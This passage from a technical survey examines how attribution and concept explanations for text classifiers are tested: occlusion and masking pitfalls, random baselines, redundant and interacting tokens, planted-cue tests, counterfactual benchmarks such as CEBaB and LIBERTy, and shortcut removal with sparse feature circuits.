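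The study also didn't mask random tokens for comparison, and another of its results suggests that it should have. When the team ranked tokens by the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, masking the top half raised the plain classifier's probability of dementia by 0.33. The team's explanation is that most of the tokens with the largest attributions were evidence against dementia. That may be right, but masking half of any transcript might also make the speech look impaired and so raise the probability, whichever tokens are masked. This would counteract the drop from masking tokens that support a dementia prediction, and the deletion scores in the table would then understate how much those tokens matter. Masking random halves of the transcripts would show which explanation is right. Comparing models by such scores is risky in any case, because *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and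 Japkowicz, 2023) found large differences in them between otherwise comparable classifiers.

The highlights were also unstable. The tokens that most favoured dementia included "reach", "something" and "cookies", and those that most opposed it included "okay", "lid" and "curtains". Anyone describing the picture would use many of these words. When the team scored the prompt-based model's tokens with a second attribution method, Partition SHAP, the two methods agreed on the direction of only 11 of the 20 most extreme tokens, when about ten would be expected by chance. "Cookies" favoured dementia according to one method and opposed it according to the other. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between seeds, since the SHAP scores are from one trained model and the others are averages over five. Still, either list would give a clinician very weak evidence about a patient's speech.

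### How ordinary attributions do against random tokens

Huang and Chan (2026) included the random control, and their results are a reason for caution about highlights. They compared eight attribution methods with random scores on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which classified film reviews (IMDB), single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). They masked tokens at random, with probabilities based on the scores, and kept the expected amount of masking the same for every method. They then averaged the results over amounts from 5% to 95%.

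When the test kept only the high-scoring tokens, all eight methods beat random scores on all three datasets with both models. Removing those tokens tests more directly whether they drive the prediction, and random scores did surprisingly well in that test. On SST-2, random scores beat seven of the eight methods with one model and all eight with the other. On IMDB, they beat five with one model and two with the other.

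The measure may partly explain this result, because it records how much the model's whole output distribution changes in any direction, not how far the predicted class's probability falls. Random gaps scattered through a short sentence can make it unreadable, which can change the output a lot even when the words that favour the class remain. The attributions might score better on a measure that tracks one fixed class.

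On SST-2 with Llama, most methods had an advantage over random scores only when the text kept 50% to 65% of its tokens. In the removal test, some gained an advantage once at least 60% of the tokens were gone. This matters more than the first finding for displays that highlight only a handful of words in a sentence, as most do, because the advantage was missing in that range. Huang and Chan don't know whether the model needs more context than a few words provide or whether the methods rank the wrong tokens highest.

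In some settings, attributions usually beat a random baseline. In *ICE* (2026), both attention-based and gradient-based scores did so roughly 85% to 95% of the time on IMDB with capable models. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, gradient-based scores won 97.2% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but the same model's results on SST-2 were close to chance. An attribution method that passes the test on one task may therefore fail it on another, even with the same model.

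A ranking by concept activation needs its own test, even if integrated gradients or attention gave good results on a similar task. The ranking doesn't use the class score, so it is less likely to find the tokens that matter for the class. For a short news item, testing all the occlusions, including every random pair, takes fewer than a thousand runs of the classifier.

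## Why occlusion tests can mislead

Running the classifier a few hundred times will show how far the World probability falls without the AFP tag, but not why. The probability may fall because the classifier relied on the tag, or because the altered text is unlike any in the training data. It can also stay the same even though the classifier relies heavily on the tag, if other words compensate for its absence.

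### Texts with holes in them

Occlusion tests take a classifier trained on whole texts and give it texts with words deleted or replaced by mask tokens. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they are of a kind absent from the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the extreme example of a BERT model fine-tuned on a sentiment dictionary to label single words. If each prediction is explained by replacing the word with a mask token, every occluded input is the same lone mask token. No training example has taught the classifier how to score that input, so the score depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings, yet every explanation uses it.

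Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that one cannot tell whether a fall in the score comes from missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues think a stronger argument is needed, because for a given classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the change in score. A classifier that found the occluded text familiar would be a different classifier. They object instead that people take a highlight to reflect what the classifier learned from data, so a score that partly reflects a random seed misleads them. This argument is better because it also shows when the problem is harmless, such as when someone wants to know how a classifier treats redacted documents.

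The damage often pushes predictions towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a classifier of medical images that leans towards "healthy" when unimportant regions are masked, even though the tumour is still visible. A news classifier could have a similar bias. If missing words push it towards Sports, removing almost anything from the basketball report will lower the World probability, and the AFP tag will look influential whether or not it is. If they push it towards World, the prediction may stay the same even when the removed tag mattered. Occluding random tokens in texts of every class will show which class becomes more likely. The paper corrects the bias with a calibration step that needs only the class probabilities. This can remove a general bias, but it is unlikely to correct for how a specific gap affects a specific sentence.

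Occlusion results can be ambiguous even with careful controls. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) examines 98 posts that three classifiers combined classified correctly although one of them was wrong. Removing the five words on which their attributions differed most changed more decisions than removing five words on which they agreed or five random words. But the paper cautions that the words with the most different attributions may simply be the most informative ones, and that removing them changes the surrounding context.

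### What to put in the gap

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Each method removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Accuracy was highest with mask tokens and with blocked attention, which stops every other position from using the removed token. For RoBERTa on sentences from film reviews, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. For BERT, it was up to 10.5 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens.

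Averaging the predictions over words proposed by a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best method, even though the resulting texts look the most natural. Accuracy may be a poor measure here, because a replacement word can change the correct label. If the language model turns "a great film" into "a dull film", a classifier that answers "negative" is correct.

| Replacement | Advantage | How it can mislead |
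|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Works with any classifier | Moves the remaining words together, often ungrammatically |
| Mask token | Keeps the text's length and is familiar from BERT's pretraining | Fine-tuning can make the classifier forget what it means; Pythia has none |
| Blocked attention | Needs no special token | Needs access to the model's internals, and the gap may still be unfamiliar |
| Neutral word, such as "the" | Is an ordinary token | May not be neutral for this classifier, and a row of them is as odd as a row of masks |
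| Model-written infill | Usually reads naturally | Can restore the clue or add a new one |

How tokens are removed still matters for recent models. In *ICE*, measured faithfulness differed by up to 44 percentage points between deleting tokens and replacing them with tokens drawn from similar text. With deletion, 18 of 56 English set-ups scored worse than a randomised baseline. Replacement may have the opposite fault, since it can preserve some of the signal and so understate faithfulness.

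Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found much less difference between deletion and masking. They kept only the words that people had marked as the reason for a label, and deleted or masked the rest. Across tasks, the average sufficiency scores from the two methods correlated at 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia. The two findings are compatible, because deletion and masking both leave a gap in the text, while an infill puts new words there. Whether to fill the gap may matter more than whether to delete or mask.

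Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They average over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the language model finds it in that position. They score the words of a prompt by their effect on a generated response, but the formula works equally well with a class $y$:

$$A_t = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_v P(v \mid x_{\setminus t})\, P(y \mid x_{t \leftarrow v})} .$$

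Here $x_{t \leftarrow v}$ is the text with $v$ at position $t$. This score can understate a word's effect when the context makes the word easy to predict. Suppose we test the tag's second "AFP", and the language model gives "AFP" a 95% chance of following "(AFP)". If the World probability is 0.90 with that word and 0.30 with any other, the average is $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.87$. The score is then $\log(0.90/0.87) \approx 0.03$, although any other word would have lowered the probability by 0.60. Replacing both copies together avoids this problem. Computing the exact sum also requires running the classifier once for every token in the vocabulary.

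For a short news item, it is easy to try several replacements. An effect that appears with mask tokens, deletion and a few different infills is much less likely to be an artefact than one that appears with deletion alone.

### Training the classifier on masked text

A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues put every training text into the batch twice, once whole and once with only a random 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. In their test with BERT, accuracy on occluded texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

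*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* extends the idea to masking any share of tokens, from 0% to 100%, while leaving half of each fine-tuning batch unmasked. RoBERTa classifiers trained this way lost no accuracy overall on 16 datasets, though they needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning prepares classifiers poorly for masked tokens: classifiers trained that way did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common class.

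The paper also checks whether the internal activations on masked texts resemble those on validation texts masked at random. Only the classifiers trained on masked text passed consistently. Failing this check is a good reason to distrust the occlusion results, but passing doesn't prove that the masking is harmless, because a statistical test can miss a difference.

This remedy works best if developers adopt it before deployment, because retraining an existing classifier on masked text produces a new classifier, which is the one the explanation then applies to. Masked training is also harder for models like Pythia, which have no mask token. The paper suggests adding one during further pretraining, or telling an instruction-following model that some of the content is redacted, but leaves both for future work.

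### Retraining after each removal

An older approach, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), trains a new classifier for every level of occlusion. Hooker and colleagues introduced it for images. For text, it masks the highest-ranked 10% of tokens throughout the dataset, trains a new classifier on the result and measures its accuracy, then does the same for 20%, 30% and so on. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than with random masking. Each new classifier has trained on masked text, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it.

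Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and changed it because redundant words can hide a word's importance. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a classifier retrained on the masked text can still recognise a positive review even if "great" was important to the original. Their version recalculates the attributions after each round, so "liked" can be masked next. Across eight datasets and two types of network, no attribution method was best in every case. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients did better than plain gradients on film reviews and worse on three artificial reasoning tasks.

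Retraining can also leak the label. Because the attributions explain the true label, occlusion may remove "bad" from negative reviews but leave it in positive ones, so the word's presence then reveals that a review is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make an attribution method look worse than it is.

A more basic objection is that retraining tests new classifiers instead of the original one. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a type of model and not a specific one. In effect, retraining measures which tokens in the dataset carry information about the class. Suppose the original news classifier relies on the AFP tag and ignores "Olympic". An explanation that highlights "Olympic" could pass, because masking that word makes the task harder for any new classifier. One that highlights the tag could fail, because new classifiers can learn to use the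 country names instead.

Later methods have mostly moved away from retraining. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts that work on the ROAD method showed the shape of the mask can itself reveal the class, and that ROAD fills in the gaps instead of retraining. The paper's own method regenerates the video without the removed content and compares the result with an equal number of random deletions. Filling the gaps again raises the question of what to put in them, but it tests the original model. Retraining can still help to compare attribution methods on a dataset, but it is unsuitable for explaining one prediction by one classifier.

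### Words that can replace each other

Unnatural inputs are not the only problem. Take an invented classifier of film reviews whose logit for the positive class is

$$s = 4\max(\text{great}, \text{superb}) - 2,$$

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't.

| Review contains | Logit | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| "great" and "superb" | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only "superb" | 2 | 0.88 |
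| Only "great" | 2 | 0.88 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 |

Occluding one word at a time gives both words a score of zero, although they are the only words in the review that affect the prediction. Removing them together lowers the probability by 0.76. Keeping only one of them gives a sufficiency score of zero, which means that word alone is enough to preserve the probability. Ablating concepts one at a time misleads in the same way when either of two concepts is enough to support the prediction.

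*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) explains why single-token scores cannot fully describe a case where removing either of two words alone has no effect but removing both does. Each score should equal the effect of removing its own word, which is zero, but the scores should also add up to the effect of removing both, which is not zero.

The remedy is to remove sets of tokens, but the number of sets grows quickly with their size. A text of 40 tokens has a manageable 780 pairs, but 9,880 sets of three and 658,008 sets of five. At each step, beam search tries adding one more token to each set it has kept, then keeps only the most promising results. A narrow beam can still fail on the film review, because removing "great" first changes nothing and so looks no better than removing "the".

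Hase and colleagues' search starts from ten random sets of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens, keeping only changes that improve the score. They allowed every method about 1,000 runs per explanation. On yes-or-no questions, the sets found by the search had a comprehensiveness of 0.73. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text, reached 0.52. Trying random sets and keeping the best reached 0.56.

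AG News may be especially prone to redundancy. Edin and colleagues used beam search to find the largest and smallest possible effects of occlusion. Keeping five candidates at each step was enough on their other datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that several words must be occluded together before the prediction changes. If they are right, testing words one at a time is least reliable on texts like the basketball report.

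Search can also mislead because it optimises the number it reports. After 1,000 attempts it will probably find some set with a large effect, perhaps only because occluding that set happens to damage the text. A fairer control than one random set is to repeat the search, with the same number of runs, on sets that exclude the highlighted tokens. If this second search finds an equally effective set without the AFP tag, the tag is not the only possible explanation.

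Learned masks avoid a separate search for every text. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) train a second network to give each token a value between 0 and 1, and multiply the token's embedding by that value. Training rewards masks that keep the class recognisable from the visible part, leave the classifier uncertain about the hidden part, and form continuous stretches. They tested the method on DNA sequences, not prose. On the broadest of three levels of classification, the classifier's accuracy was 99.05% for full sequences and 98.39% with the masks, but it fell to 76.42% when they rounded the mask values to 0 or 1.

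The fall suggests that much of the information came from tokens that a display would show as hidden. Multiplying an embedding by 0.25 shortens it but leaves its direction unchanged, so the token is still identifiable. The abrupt zeros may also have disrupted the classifier. Either way, the rounded mask is the one to test, because a display usually shows each token as either highlighted or not.

Repetition can also inflate credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that each copy of a repeated passage adds another item to remove, so the copies can receive more total credit without adding information. Its alternative method shifts credit to passages that contribute something unique. That is reasonable for retrieved documents, but it could understate the influence of the "AFP" tag on a classifier that responds more strongly to two copies of the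 tag than to one.

### Words that work only together

Negation causes a different error. Suppose the logit for the positive class is $2 \cdot \text{good} - 4 \cdot \text{good} \cdot \text{not}$. For "not good" the logit is −2, so the probability of the negative class is 0.88. Removing "not" lowers that probability to 0.12, and removing "good" lowers it to 0.50. One-at-a-time occlusion therefore counts "good" as evidence for the negative class, although "good" by itself makes the prediction positive. Removing both words also gives 0.50, a drop of 0.38 compared with 0.76 for "not" alone, so the whole phrase appears to matter only half as much as one of its words.

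Four runs are enough to detect this. If $s$ is the logit of the predicted class, the interaction between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i}) - s(x_{\setminus j}) + s(x_{\setminus \{i,j\}}) .$$

The interaction is $2 - (-2) - 0 + 0 = 4$ for "not good" and $2 - 2 - 2 + (-2) = -4$ for "great" and "superb". A positive value means the words add more support together than separately, and a negative value means they overlap. If the value is zero, the single scores add up to the joint score. Logits work best here too, because converting them to probabilities can create interactions that the logits don't have.

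Many tasks depend on such combinations. In a fact-checking example from Sun, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two occurrences supports the verdict. Highlighting them as a pair can show that match, but scoring each one separately can't.

Tests that remove pairs or spans need matching controls. Removing a phrase damages a sentence differently from removing scattered words, so the effect of removing a four-word phrase should be compared with the effects of removing other four-word phrases. The formula also covers only two items at a time, so it can miss a clue that depends on three words.

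### Confident predictions from leftover words

Highlighted tokens can get a good sufficiency score without carrying the evidence, as Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, recalculating the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same.

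One model classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted "contradiction" with a probability of 0.977. When the second sentence was cut to "dancing", the model still predicted "contradiction", with a probability of 0.706, even though that word agrees with the first sentence. On average, the second sentences shrank to 1.5 words.

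People could no longer do the task reliably with only the remaining words. For pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, their accuracy fell from 76% to 28%. They also showed little preference between these words and the words left by random removal. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' behavior to overconfidence, since the models were never trained to be uncertain about fragments.

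Removing words also changed the importance scores of the remaining words. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of one supposedly unimportant word. A ranking calculated once from the full text can therefore be out of date after the first few removals.

To address this, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about the leftovers. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but the average leftover in the sentence task grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words. This fine-tuning conflicts less than it seems to with masked training, which teaches a classifier to predict the right class from random fragments, because if the fragments contain no evidence, the best the classifier can do is learn how common each class is.

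These models predate today's classifiers, but the problem persists. On one dataset, Hase and colleagues found fragments that BERT classified with an average of 0.21 more confidence than the full text. Masked training only reduced this difference to 0.20. However, higher confidence is not always a fault. Kamp and colleagues cite a film review in which "the greatest family-oriented" gets a higher positive probability than the whole sentence, presumably because the other words weaken the praise. It is therefore important to read the leftover words before trusting a good sufficiency score.

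### What sufficiency scores predict

Kamp and colleagues asked whether sufficiency scores at least show how useful a set of words is. They used six datasets, ranging from hate speech to grammatical tasks, in which people had marked words as reasons for the label. If a low score means that the marked words are informative, a model should more easily learn which words people marked, and training a classifier to attend to those words should improve its predictions.

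The scores did not reliably predict the improvement from training on the marked words. The clearest relationship across datasets was for BERT, where lower scores went with larger improvements, but the correlation of −0.49 was far from significant with only six independent tasks ($p = 0.33$). The scores were unrelated to the ability to identify the marked words.

For individual texts, the pattern was reversed, and high scores tended to accompany correct predictions. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures how the other words interact with the marked ones, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

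Part of that pattern may follow from how the score is calculated. The paper illustrates the score with the probability of the true class. If the experiments also used that class, a score above 0.5 requires the full text to give the true class a probability above 0.5, which makes the prediction correct. A score below −0.5 requires that probability to be below 0.5, which makes the prediction wrong when there are two classes. The paper reports these exact thresholds for BERT on a two-class task.

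The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on that pattern. A sufficiency score compares the marked words with their context and doesn't measure how much information the words contain. The study used human-marked words, so it doesn't show how well the score ranks highlights from concept activations or attributions. Still, it does show that a score of 0.10 means little unless we compare it with scores for other sets of words from the same text.

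### Scores from different classifiers

Comprehensiveness is also hard to compare between classifiers. Edin and colleagues give an example of two classifiers that each add up four weighted clues. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Suppose an explanation ranks the clues perfectly in both. Removing them in order lowers the first classifier's score by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its comprehensiveness is the average, 0.75. For the second, the average is 0.90. The second is higher because that classifier relies on fewer clues, even though the explanations are equally faithful.

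They therefore search for the highest and lowest averages that any order of removal can produce, and rescale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}} .$$

On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one. Rescaling the scores often changed which classifier appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On AG News, classifier rankings by comprehensiveness before and after rescaling had a Kendall's tau correlation of only 0.25. Rankings of attribution methods for the same classifier hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.90.

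This affects the evidence on masked training, which lowered the comprehensiveness of the best random sets on yes-or-no questions from 0.56 to 0.32. Hase and colleagues interpret such falls as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had made high scores too easy to reach. They may be right, but the new classifier may also rely on more words.

Rescaling takes a lot of computation where redundancy is common. By Edin and colleagues' formula, a 37-word AG News item with 1,000 candidates per step needs about 1.4 million classifier runs. Rescaling also uses limits calculated from occluded texts, so it can't correct for a classifier that behaves strangely on them. Anyone comparing highlights for a single classifier can skip it.

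### False positives and false negatives

An occlusion test gives a false positive when it attributes an effect to the highlighted tokens that isn't due to the classifier's use of them, and a false negative when it misses their influence. Most errors in these tests can produce either.

| Source of error | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural input | The gap pushes the classifier away from the predicted class | The gap pushes it towards the predicted class |
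| Infill | The new words support another class | The new words restore the missing clue |
| Redundancy | Repeated passages collect extra credit | Another word takes over from the removed one |
| Interaction | A word gets credit that depends on its partner | Removing a whole phrase cancels opposite effects |
| Overconfidence on fragments | A meaningless leftover passes the sufficiency test | Confidence stays high after the removal of real evidence |
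| Retraining | The word is informative in the data but the original classifier ignores it | The new classifier learns to use other words |
| Comparison between classifiers | One classifier relies on few words, so its scores look high | The other relies on many words, so its scores look low |

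## Testing explanations where the answer is known

Nobody knows in advance whether the AFP tag made the classifier label the basketball report World, so a wrong explanation could easily go unnoticed. A safer approach is to test a method first on cases where the right answer is known. Researchers can plant a cue that decides the class, change one concept in a text, remove a shortcut that the training data forced on the classifier, or replace the concepts with random ones.

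### Planting a cue

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) checked whether attribution methods find artificial tokens that decide the class. The study was prompted by the fact that these methods often give contradictory results. For one film-review sentence that a BERT model had classified, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of all the tokens, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle.

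Their test works as follows:

1. Invent tokens that never occur in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label by the cue, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Run both on test texts that all contain a cue. The first should be right nearly every time and the second only half the time.
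5. Apply each attribution method to the first classifier and see whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step establishes the correct answer that explanations are tested against. Classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the cue texts correctly, while those trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly, so the label could be predicted only from the cue. Averaged over the cues, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

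The team planted three kinds of cue. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, the token affects the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, "#0" and "#1" are both present, and their order determines the label. The last two imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little by itself.

The score is the share of the $k$ planted tokens that appear among the method's top $k$. These are the results for single sentences from film reviews, with BERT and with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token:

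| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

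The first method scores each token by the length of the gradient of the class score with respect to the token's embedding. The second uses the dot product of that gradient with the embedding. On the ordered pair, the first is the best of the four for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, while the second is the reverse. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

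A method's score also depends on the kind of cue. With the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time on all three datasets, but on long film reviews it found only 35% of the tokens when the cue depended on a second token. Testing only the single-token cue would have overstated its reliability. Small settings can also change the score substantially. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered the score from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients, the method behind the AFP highlights, the score for a single token in long reviews was 0.99 with a mask-token baseline and 0.28 with a padding baseline. Pythia-1B has no mask token, so the choice of baseline is worth testing for that model.

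These figures come from one training run per classifier, on two-class tasks in English. The winning method scores tokens by a length, which has no sign, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the class from one that opposes it. The simplest cue, a single token, can't expose this weakness because each test text contains only the token for its own label.

Bastings and colleagues tested attributions towards the class, but their design would suit concept highlights just as well. One could plant a token in a fifth of the AG News articles, label those articles World, and extract concepts from a classifier trained on the data. One could then check whether any concept activates on the planted token, whether the display highlights that token, and whether ablating the concept changes the predicted class. A failure would be serious because a planted token is about the easiest cue to detect, as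 it is perfectly reliable and has no other meaning. The AFP tag is a weaker clue that appears alongside other clues to world news, so a method could find every planted token and still be wrong about the tag.

### Changing one concept in the text

A second design tests whether a method can predict how much a concept affects the classifier's output. Researchers edit a text to change one concept, run the classifier on both versions, and compare the difference in output with the method's estimate.

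Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, did this with BERT classifiers. Their own method trains a second copy of BERT to lose all information about one concept while keeping information about a related concept that might be confused with it. The estimated effect is the difference between the predictions of a classifier built on the original BERT and one built on the altered copy. To measure the true effect of adjectives on sentiment, the team deleted the adjectives from reviews and reran the original classifier. They also created datasets in which adjectives were increasingly tied to positive labels. The simple alternative in the last column compares the average predictions for texts with and without the concept:

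| Link between adjectives and positive labels | Measured effect | CausaLM's estimate | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| Weak | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 |
| Strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |

The simple comparison misses most of the effect, which is a good reason not to judge a concept by the average predictions for the texts where it occurs. CausaLM's estimates are close to the measured effects in all three cases. For gender and race, which the team changed by swapping names and pronouns, its average error was 0.026. That is small compared with the effect of adjectives, but race had a measured effect of only 0.014 in the balanced data, so an estimate with that error could not show whether race mattered. The measured effect of adjectives is also an imperfect reference, because removing them leaves gaps in the review like those that make occlusion tests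 hard to interpret.

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) avoided the holes by paying crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews. The workers were asked to change what each review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leave everything else alone. For example, a worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the praise for the decor and the complaint about the waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled every text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

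If $x$ is a review, $x'$ its edited version and $f$ the classifier's scores for the five possible star ratings, the measured effect is $f(x') - f(x)$. An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing $x'$. Its error is the average distance

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x') \in D} \text{dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; E(x)\big),$$

where $E(x)$ is the method's estimate and $D$ is the set of edited pairs. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, which compare the direction of the effect, its size, or both.

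A baseline replaced $f(x')$ with the classifier's scores for another real review that had the aspect labels the edited review should have. This crude substitute beat nearly every other method, including TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM. Only a regression on the aspect labels and iterative nullspace projection (INLP) equalled it on any of the distances. INLP, which repeatedly removes from the hidden state any direction that reveals the concept, tied for best on the distance that compares direction.

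The comparison favored the baseline, though, because it had the predicted labels of all four aspects and information about the change itself, for instance food from positive to negative. TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither, so they had to give the same answer whether the edited review called the lobster terrible or no longer mentioned it. The team had to adapt both methods, which were not built to predict the effect of a particular edit. The result still counts against reading their scores as the size of a concept's effect.

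### Newer benchmarks

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that even human edits only approximate what the text would have been if the concept had been different. They wrote equations that determine how concepts depend on each other, and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into texts of about 300 to 350 words. The three datasets consist of interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. To create the second version of a text, they changed one concept, recalculated every concept that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same outline and author profile.

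They scored each method by its error and by how often it correctly ranked the effects of two changes. On the second measure, a perfect score is 1 and random guessing would score about 0.5. The figures are averages over the datasets and the five classifiers they explained, except those for erasure, which cover only the symptom texts and the open models.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Correct order |
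|---|---|---|
| Most similar text, judged by a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Most similar text, judged by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Most similar text, judged by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Text rewritten by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erased from the hidden state | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The first three methods look for a real text that has the changed concept and otherwise resembles the original, so the simple idea behind the CEBaB baseline again performed best. Toker and colleagues included ConceptSHAP only in a comparison of which concepts matter most overall. In the two examples they give for it, it identified one of the three most influential concepts.

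Texts rewritten by a language model did better than matching on CEBaB but worse here. Toker and colleagues think that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps when human edits are the reference. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also measure different things. In the job applications, gender affects the applicant's quality only through education, work experience and similar factors. Changing the gender therefore changes those too, so a classifier that did not use gender directly would still show a gender effect. That effect is the right measure of how the outcome would differ for a person of another gender, but an edit that changes only the AFP tag is a better reference for testing whether the classifier used the tag.

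Of these methods, concept erasure is the closest to the ablations used on classifier concepts, and it has had mixed results. INLP estimated the direction of effects well in CEBaB but greatly overestimated the effects of gender and race in Feder and colleagues' experiments, and a related method came last in the table above. Removing a direction from a hidden state is a different intervention from removing an idea from a text, so we can't assume that its effect predicts what would happen if the text were changed.

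All of these benchmarks give the methods a list of named concepts, so none tests highlighted tokens or concepts that an algorithm found by itself. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends the approach to explanations in prose. It measures how changing each concept in a question alters a language model's answer, and compares this with how often the concept appears in the model's own explanations.

A concept that stands for a text's meaning should also stay active when the text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with TopK SAEs for GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. Common concepts nearly always stayed active. Rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 65% of the time in the smallest SAE and 59% in the largest. The main cause was the number of units allowed to be active at once. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare concepts from 65%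 to 50% on average, even though the reconstructions improved. Many rare concepts are only just strong enough to be among the active units, so a slight change of wording can make them inactive.

Huang and colleagues recognise that some concepts are about wording. A concept for the AFP tag should disappear when a paraphrase drops the tag. If the World concept disappears when a paraphrase keeps the tag and rewords only the rest of the report, "AFP tag" is a poor account of what activates the concept.

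### Removing a known shortcut

The third design starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong concepts. If an explanation correctly identifies those concepts, deleting them should repair the classifier. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran this test in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) on a classifier of short professional biographies, built on the small language model Pythia-70M.

The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every label right by using gender. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The team used a gradient-based estimate to find the 67 SAE units that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. For each unit, they looked at the texts that activated it and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They set to zero the 55 units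 they judged irrelevant to the occupation, many of which were related to gender.

| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 SAE units removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 SAE units removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
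| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column of figures shows the share of biographies for which the predicted occupation matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50%. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of occupation and gender on which the classifier performed worst.

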